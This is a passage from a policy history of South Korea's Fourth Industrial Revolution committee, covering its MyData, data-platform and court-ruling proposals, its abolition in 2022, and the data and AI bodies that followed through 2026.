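The second agreement was a plan for a general right to data transfer, which MyData needed to grow beyond finance. The existing right covered only credit data, so it did not let patients move their hospital records or phone customers move their call records. On 11 June 2021 the committee approved a plan to extend MyData to every industry.

Under the plan, a hospital, telecoms company or other business would in principle have to send all of a person's data to a designated MyData operator if that person asked. Cha's *MyData Full-Scale Promotion* reports that the general right would go into the Personal Information Protection Act, and that industry-specific laws could depart from it only where the industry's special character justified this. The duty would apply to large companies first. The plan also provided for intermediaries and fees, to give the businesses handing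 over data some incentive to cooperate.

Standardisation was likely to take time. Kim Tae-hoon said that the financial industry alone had needed about two years to put its data into a common form, and a working group under the privacy commission would now have to do the same across industries. Kim also called the scheme the widest in the world, saying that Europeans could transfer only their bank account details. This understated Europeans' rights, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already contained a general right to data portability. South Korea's financial scheme was still broad, covering eight industries, including insurance and electronic payments.

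Yoon said that companies had long asked for these changes and that ministries should "actively cooperate" to produce results. The government planned to take its privacy bill to the Cabinet on 15 June, according to *Government to Expand 'MyData' Across All Financial Sectors* (Son, 2021). The National Assembly did not pass the amendments to the Personal Information Protection Act until 2023, after the committee had been abolished. The amendments included the general right to data transfer, wider scope to process data for a contract without consent, and official evaluation of privacy policies. So the substance of both hackathon agreements largely became law, though the right to data transfer took effect only in March 2025, starting with healthcare and telecommunications.

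### Data platforms and public purchases

On the same day in June, the committee approved a plan for data platforms, the sites where companies and agencies offer data to others. Sixteen platforms already existed, each for its own field, so a user had to know where to look. The committee wanted to connect them to an "integrated data map" where anyone could search them all. The platforms would describe their data in standard terms, state where it came from and update it on a schedule.

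At the same meeting, the science ministry presented a strategy to carry out this recommendation, with 15 more platforms and vouchers for companies that could not analyse data themselves. Song Kyung-hee, a ministry official, expected that public bodies would be able to choose data services from an approved catalogue and buy them in two or three days instead of two or three months. The committee and the ministry had evidently coordinated beforehand, as Yoon's 2020 operating plan had intended.

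The next recommendation, approved on 6 July, covered public bodies' purchases of data from companies. Nobody knew how much data these bodies were buying, and they had little experience of pricing it. Koo's *Public Institutions Lead Fair Data Purchases* describes 12 tasks meant to create a regular market. The government would list data purchases separately in its budget guidelines, publish a standard contract and a method for estimating prices, and announce in advance what public bodies expected to buy. A body making a large purchase would have to order the data separately, so that its cost was not hidden in a bigger service contract.

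Yoon called the plan a "meaningful achievement" because it addressed data companies' demand for fair market prices. The plan benefited those companies, but its benefit to the public was less direct because it depended on whether agencies used the data to make better decisions. It is unclear how many of the 12 tasks the ministries completed, or whether the special committee's work on business registration numbers became a formal recommendation.

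### Putting court rulings online

On 28 October 2021, the committee, chaired by Yoon, approved a proposal to the judiciary and the government to put court rulings online. At the time, the public could find online only criminal rulings from 2013 onwards and civil rulings from 2015 onwards. Rulings still open to appeal were mostly unavailable. The courts charged a fee for each ruling and supplied it as a PDF, which is awkward for software to process.

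The committee asked for all rulings to be open, including earlier ones and those not yet final. It also wanted the courts to abolish the fees, improve the word search and supply the text through an open API so that other programs could retrieve it automatically. According to Cha's *Will Internet Access to Court Rulings Be Allowed?*, the committee argued that people had a constitutional right to know, that open rulings would make trials fairer and prevent needless lawsuits, and that companies could use them to build better legal services.

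The obvious objection was privacy, because a ruling may describe a person's finances, health or family. A defendant convicted at a first trial may also later win on appeal. The committee therefore proposed better methods of anonymisation and said that opening non-final criminal rulings required social consensus and measures to protect the people involved. It had no power over the judiciary, so Yoon could only hope that the proposal would lead the courts and the government to discuss how to use the data "more safely".

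A national meeting of judges' representatives had already resolved in January 2021 to expand access to rulings, as Choi reported in *Judges' Representative Meeting Resolves to "Disclose Judgments and Expand Criminal Electronic Litigation"*. The National Assembly had also acted before the committee, amending the Civil Procedure Act in 2020 so that non-final civil rulings would go online from January 2023. That left the question of non-final criminal rulings, where the privacy objection was strongest.

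That question remained open for years, partly because lawyers and technology companies wanted different things. In a September 2025 survey of 2,096 Seoul lawyers, 94.2% favoured wider access, according to Asia Economy's *94% of Lawyers Support Greater Disclosure of Court Rulings*. But 55.9% wanted different rules for lawyers and everyone else. Their most common reason, at 36.5%, was to stop others from collecting rulings for profit. The Korean Bar Association argued that even anonymised rulings would leak personal information, and asked that lawyers get access first.

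Legal technology companies wanted the rulings open to everyone. Because rulings were hard to get, one of these companies, LBox, had built a business collecting lower-court rulings, anonymising them and selling access to law firms. Bizhankook's *Judgments are Money* reports that most lawyers paid tens of thousands of won a month for such services. Interest in AI strengthened the companies' case, and in July 2025 an advisory panel to the court administration recommended wider access to rulings for training AI, according to MLex's *South Korean judicial panel urges broader access to court data* (2025).

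In December 2025 the Democratic Party brought a bill to the floor of the National Assembly that would let the public view and copy criminal rulings that were not yet final. The opposition People Power Party began a filibuster, and its first speaker, Kwak Gyu-taek, disputed that full disclosure was the only way to restore trust in the courts. But according to Asia Economy's *People Power Party Launches Filibuster Again* (2025), the party was blocking every bill that week in protest at eight others, so the filibuster is weak evidence of how strongly it opposed this one. The bill presumably passed on 12 December, because the Assembly could deal with only one filibustered bill a day and Asia Economy reported that the next bill, on bank lending rates, passed on the 13th.

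Even rulings open to the public may omit what readers most want to know. The civic group 참여연대 (People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy) objected when the courts anonymised a ruling in the insurrection case that followed President Yoon Suk-yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024. The group argued that most of those involved were public officials and that what they did in office was not private.

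In May 2026 the courts were still charging the fee that the committee had wanted to abolish. People who did not pay saw only about the first 1,000 characters of a ruling. At a conference covered in Asia Economy's *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees*, the judge Lee Jeong-hyun complained that this was too little to tell whether a ruling was relevant to their own case. Lee proposed ending the fee or replacing it with a subscription, and printing company names in full. Another judge, Kim Jae-nam, replied that a company's name could immediately identify the person who ran it. Kim also feared that without a fee people would download rulings in bulk and use AI to work out which court was most likely to favour them.

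## Abolition in 2022 and the bodies that followed

President Yoon Suk-yeol took office in May 2022, about six months after the committee made its proposal on court rulings. The new government soon decided to abolish the committee, although other bodies took up much of its work.

### The decision to abolish the committee

On 5 July 2022 the new president told the Cabinet that government committees hindered responsible administration. South Korea had 629 of them, up from 530 under President Lee Myung-bak, Baek reported in *Yoon Government Tightens Belt... Restructuring Presidential Committees First*. The interior ministry proposed cutting at least 30% of them, Lim reported in *Government to Significantly Restructure Unnecessary Plant Committees... Aiming for 30% Reduction*. The presidential office wanted to cut 60% to 70% of the 20 committees directly under the president.

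Ten days later the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, reported to the president that the committee would be abolished. According to Kim's *Moon Administration's 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Abolished After 5 Years*, the ministry also planned to move the intellectual property committee to the prime minister's office, leaving the space committee as the only one in the ministry's field under the president.

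The vice minister, Oh Tae-seok, had said the day before that nothing was final, and the government's wider list kept changing. On 9 July Baek expected a committee investigating deaths in the military to survive, but the government listed it for abolition in September.

The presidential office confirmed its decision on 7 September. Lim Sang-jun, the secretary for the national agenda, said the government would merge, move or abolish 13 of the 20 presidential committees. The Fourth Industrial Revolution committee was one of five it would abolish outright, according to Lee's *65% of Presidential Committees Integrated or Abolished... 'Ensuring Flexibility and Efficiency'*.

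It is unclear which legal act ended the committee, or when. Most government committees were created by statute, so abolishing them required a vote in the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. But about 10% were created by presidential decree, as Lee noted in *Yoon "Government-Affiliated Committees Must Be Reorganized"*. Moon's government had created this committee by decree, so the new government could presumably end it without the Assembly. On 7 September the presidential office still described the abolition as upcoming and planned to take the whole package to the Cabinet at the end of the month.

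The government expected modest savings of about 30 billion won a year across all its committees. Presidential committees cost 3.3 billion won a year on average, and the larger ones had 30 to 40 staff.

### The criteria and the committee's record

In July Oh Tae-seok said the science ministry was looking at how often a committee actually met, whether changed circumstances had made it unnecessary, and whether another body could absorb it. Lim Sang-jun gave similar criteria in September. The government would abolish dormant committees, merge those that overlapped, and replace those whose work an advisory group or temporary body could do. In their reported remarks, neither official said which criteria applied to this committee.

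The committee was clearly active under Sungroh Yoon. It held its 15th plenary meeting in April 2020 and its 22nd in May 2021, roughly one every eight weeks, and three more by the end of October 2021. The Data Special Committee also worked between those meetings. It is less clear how active the full committee was in its last months after that.

Baek's *Yoon Orders 'Public Sector Efficiency' with Accelerated Reorganization of Presidential Committees* reports that officials also complained that President Moon had chaired hardly any presidential committee meetings between 2019 and 2021. This is weak evidence that this committee was inactive, because Moon had given it a separate chair from the start, but it does bear on the committee's influence over ministries.

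Overlap with other bodies was a better reason for abolishing the committee. The interior ministry gave overlap as the main reason for reorganising 98 of the 246 committees on its final list, and poor performance as the main reason for 64, as Lim reported in *Four out of Ten Government Committees Face 'Abolition or Integration'*. The law that took effect in April 2022 already provided for a separate body on data policy, so the Fourth Industrial Revolution committee's largest responsibility was due to move before the new president took office.

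The new government also added to the overlap by launching its own committee on digital government five days before it confirmed the abolition. No body under the president took over the abolished committee's AI role until 2024. Politics may also have been a factor, since the presidential office had already abolished two other committees Moon had created, one on jobs and one on policy planning.

### Shin Yun-sik's case for a stronger committee

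Shin Yun-sik, a former chairman of Hanaro Telecom, agreed that the committee had mostly failed but wanted it expanded. In *Expand — not dismantle — the committee*, he blamed Moon for appointing someone else as chair, which left the committee as little more than an adviser to the science ministry.

Shin wanted President Yoon Suk-yeol to chair the committee, with the prime minister and an expert as vice chairs. It would have powers as strong as an administrative agency's, along with a secretariat and task forces to oversee projects.

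The argument rested on the need for coordination. Shin's example was a plan to train 150,000 semiconductor workers over ten years, which the education ministry had drawn up in a hurry after the president criticised the ministry. Shin argued that Samsung and SK could manage on their own and that the real shortage was of chip designers at small companies. The education ministry would have needed to plan for that with the science ministry, other ministries and companies, and they could have met through the committee.

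This is a reasonable case for having a body of this kind. Shin's evidence that the old one had failed is weaker. It consists largely of international rankings, including South Korea's rank of 49th among 64 countries on a measure of business regulation and labour market flexibility, neither of which the committee controlled. Shin also did not mention that the prime minister had become co-chair in 2021, a partial version of the same remedy.

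### When Yoon left the chair

The date Sungroh Yoon stopped being chair is uncertain. He chaired a plenary meeting on 28 October 2021. His second term would have ended in February 2022 if it lasted one year, but its length is unclear.

Yoon had probably left by the summer of 2022. On 5 July, a presidential official told reporters, without naming anyone, that all but one of the chairs of presidential committees had resigned or finished their terms, and that the remaining chair intended to continue. If Yoon was not that chair, he left before the science ministry reported that the committee would be abolished.

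### Where the committee's work went

The September plan transferred some committees and merged others, but abolished this one, so it seems to have had no legal successor. Four later bodies did similar work.

| Body and launch | Chair | Powers | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Government Committee, 2 September 2022 | Ko Jin, a private member | Advise the president; plan, coordinate and evaluate major projects | Public services and government work based on shared data |
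| National Data Policy Committee, 14 September 2022 | Prime minister | Deliberate on data policy; settle a three-year plan | Public and private data; regulation of new industries |
| National AI Committee, 26 September 2024 | President | Lead the making of national AI policy | AI technology, industry, talent, law and safety |
| Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, 2025 | President | Coordinate ministries and decide the direction of AI policy | AI across government, including the data it needs |

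The Digital Platform Government Committee served one of President Yoon Suk-yeol's main policies, a platform that would connect government data so that officials could offer services before people asked for them. The platform resembled the part of the Korea Data 119 Project that would have redesigned government work around data. The committee had 19 private members, along with the finance, science and interior ministers and the head of the privacy commission. Cha's *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launches Today* reports that Ko promised quarterly reports to the Cabinet and enough power to carry out the plans. Evidently people already doubted that another advisory committee could get ministries to act.

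The National Data Policy Committee came closest to replacing what Yoon's committee had done in 2021. It too brought ministers and private members together under the prime minister, with 15 from each side, but it was based on a statute. Park Yoon-kyu, the science ministry's second vice minister, called its launch the official start of the national data control tower, a term the government had used for the old committee 19 months earlier.

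Much of its first agenda was also familiar. It included an extension of MyData to all fields and several changes to the rules on pseudonymised data. Private organisations that combined other companies' data would be able to add their own and supply the result to third parties, which only public organisations could do before. Oh's *'National Data Policy Committee' Launched... Driving New Industry Growth Through Public-Private Synergy* gives the example of combining card payments with records of how many people pass through an area, so that a shop could plan its sales. The government also promised a single application form for combining data, because two privacy laws still had separate procedures.

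At its second meeting, in January 2023, the data committee agreed on a plan for 2023 to 2025. The plan would let users find data through a "one-window" system, much like the integrated data map of 2021. The government admitted that good data was still scarce and that MyData was inconvenient to use. The committee also reviewed a plan to spend 712.9 billion won on AI projects that year, as Oh reported in *Government to Invest 710 Billion Won to Lead 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*. So for a time the prime minister's data committee handled AI policy as well.

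### AI policy moves to the president

President Yoon Suk-yeol became chair of the National AI Committee himself in September 2024. Having the president as chair was the main change Shin had wanted for the older committee. The AI committee had 30 private members and ten ministers. Its first meeting was in the Seoul hotel where AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024).

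Some people moved from one body to the next. Oh Hye-yeon, a private member during both of Yoon's terms as chair, led the National AI Committee's subcommittee on safety and trust, and Ko Jin led the one on industry and the public sector. Kim Tae-hoon, chief executive of the finance company BankSalad, joined the data committee in 2022. He is probably the Kim Tae-hoon who explained the MyData plan for Yoon's committee in 2021.

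There is no evidence that Yoon joined any of these bodies. He was not among the 19 private members of the Digital Platform Government Committee, and he was not the vice chair or a subcommittee chair of the National AI Committee.

Under President Lee Jae Myung, the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy replaced the National AI Committee. This looks much more like a legal succession than anything that followed the 2022 abolition. According to the Ministry of Science and ICT, Articles 7 to 10 of the AI Basic Act cover the council's functions, its expert committees and members' conflicts of interest. A president therefore could not abolish it just by repealing a decree.

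In December 2025 the council published a draft action plan of 98 tasks in 12 areas, including changes to privacy and copyright law (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea council identifies 98 top tasks in national AI action plan*).

The council was disrupted even though the president chaired it. In April and May 2026 its vice chair, Lim Moon-young, and the president's senior AI secretary, Ha Jung-woo, both left to stand in by-elections. Their posts stayed empty for months, and much of the coordination fell to the science ministry. Ha, who had led the AI and data subcommittee of the Digital Platform Government Committee in 2022, lost his election and became the council's vice chair at the end of August. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, describes the vice chairmanship as a standing, minister-level post, a rank that would have helped Yoon deal with ministries. Lee (2026),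 in *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*, reports that Ha was still vice chair on 25 November, when he met American companies to discuss cooperation on AI.

Once the posts were filled, the presidential office was to coordinate ministries, the council was to work on longer-term strategy with companies and researchers, and the science ministry was to run the projects. But people in the industry worried that the three would review the same projects and slow decisions, as 장 (2026) reported in *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*. In September the government sent Kim Kyung-man, who had overseen the 2026 ethics principles at the science ministry, to run the council's support office. 김 reports that the office would help Ha coordinate projects that involve several ministries.

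The council held its third plenary meeting on 6 November 2026, a little over a year after its launch. Yoon's committee had met more than twice as often, though this comparison excludes subcommittee work. At the November meeting the council approved seven task forces, but funding them was a problem. Although the president chaired the council, it relied on ministries' budgets, as Yoon's committee had. Jo Jun-hee, the head of the AI and software industry association, pointed out that some task forces would report in March 2027, after the government had fixed that year's budget. Ha replied that the council would try to connect them to projects that ministries were already funding.

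### Data policy in 2026

Responsibility for data remained divided. The science ministry led on data for companies and AI, and the interior ministry led on opening public data. The Ministry of Data and Statistics worked on official statistics. In September 2026, it held a workshop in Seoul on making these statistics easier for AI to use, as Jun (2026) reported in *Data ministry explores AI-friendly global data standards with OECD, ADB*.

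Prime Minister Kim Min-seok chaired a meeting of ministers to bring these efforts together. Digital Today called it the first of its kind, although prime ministers had chaired both Yoon's committee and the data committee of 2022 for much the same purpose. It is unclear how large a role the data committee still plays.

The council has a data subcommittee, led by Baek Eun-ok. At the November plenary meeting, it discussed the interior ministry's "data pipeline", which had been on trial since September. The pipeline lets agencies search for and request each other's data. The ministry also cleans and combines data that several agencies need. *"데이터만 모으면 되나"…국가AI전략위서 AI 정책 실행력 도마에* (김, 2026) describes the debate.

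Baek objected to copying agencies' data onto a central platform because the government would pay twice to maintain the same data and the copy would fall out of date. Baek proposed that authorised users retrieve the data directly from each agency through a secure API. The interior ministry agreed to recommend this for data that changes often.

Jo was concerned that data alone does not produce a useful service. To tell someone whether health insurance will cover another dental cleaning, for example, an AI service needs the insurance rules as well as the date of the last cleaning, and a ministry has to find the staff and money to build the service.

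The agencies had little reason to share data, since they would do the extra work and might be blamed if something went wrong. The finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, suggested rewarding them with larger budgets and more staff. The health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, said bodies such as the national health insurer were still unsure how much they could share, and asked for standards to protect personal information when agencies linked their records. The interior ministry said it would develop a standard procedure as it gained experience.
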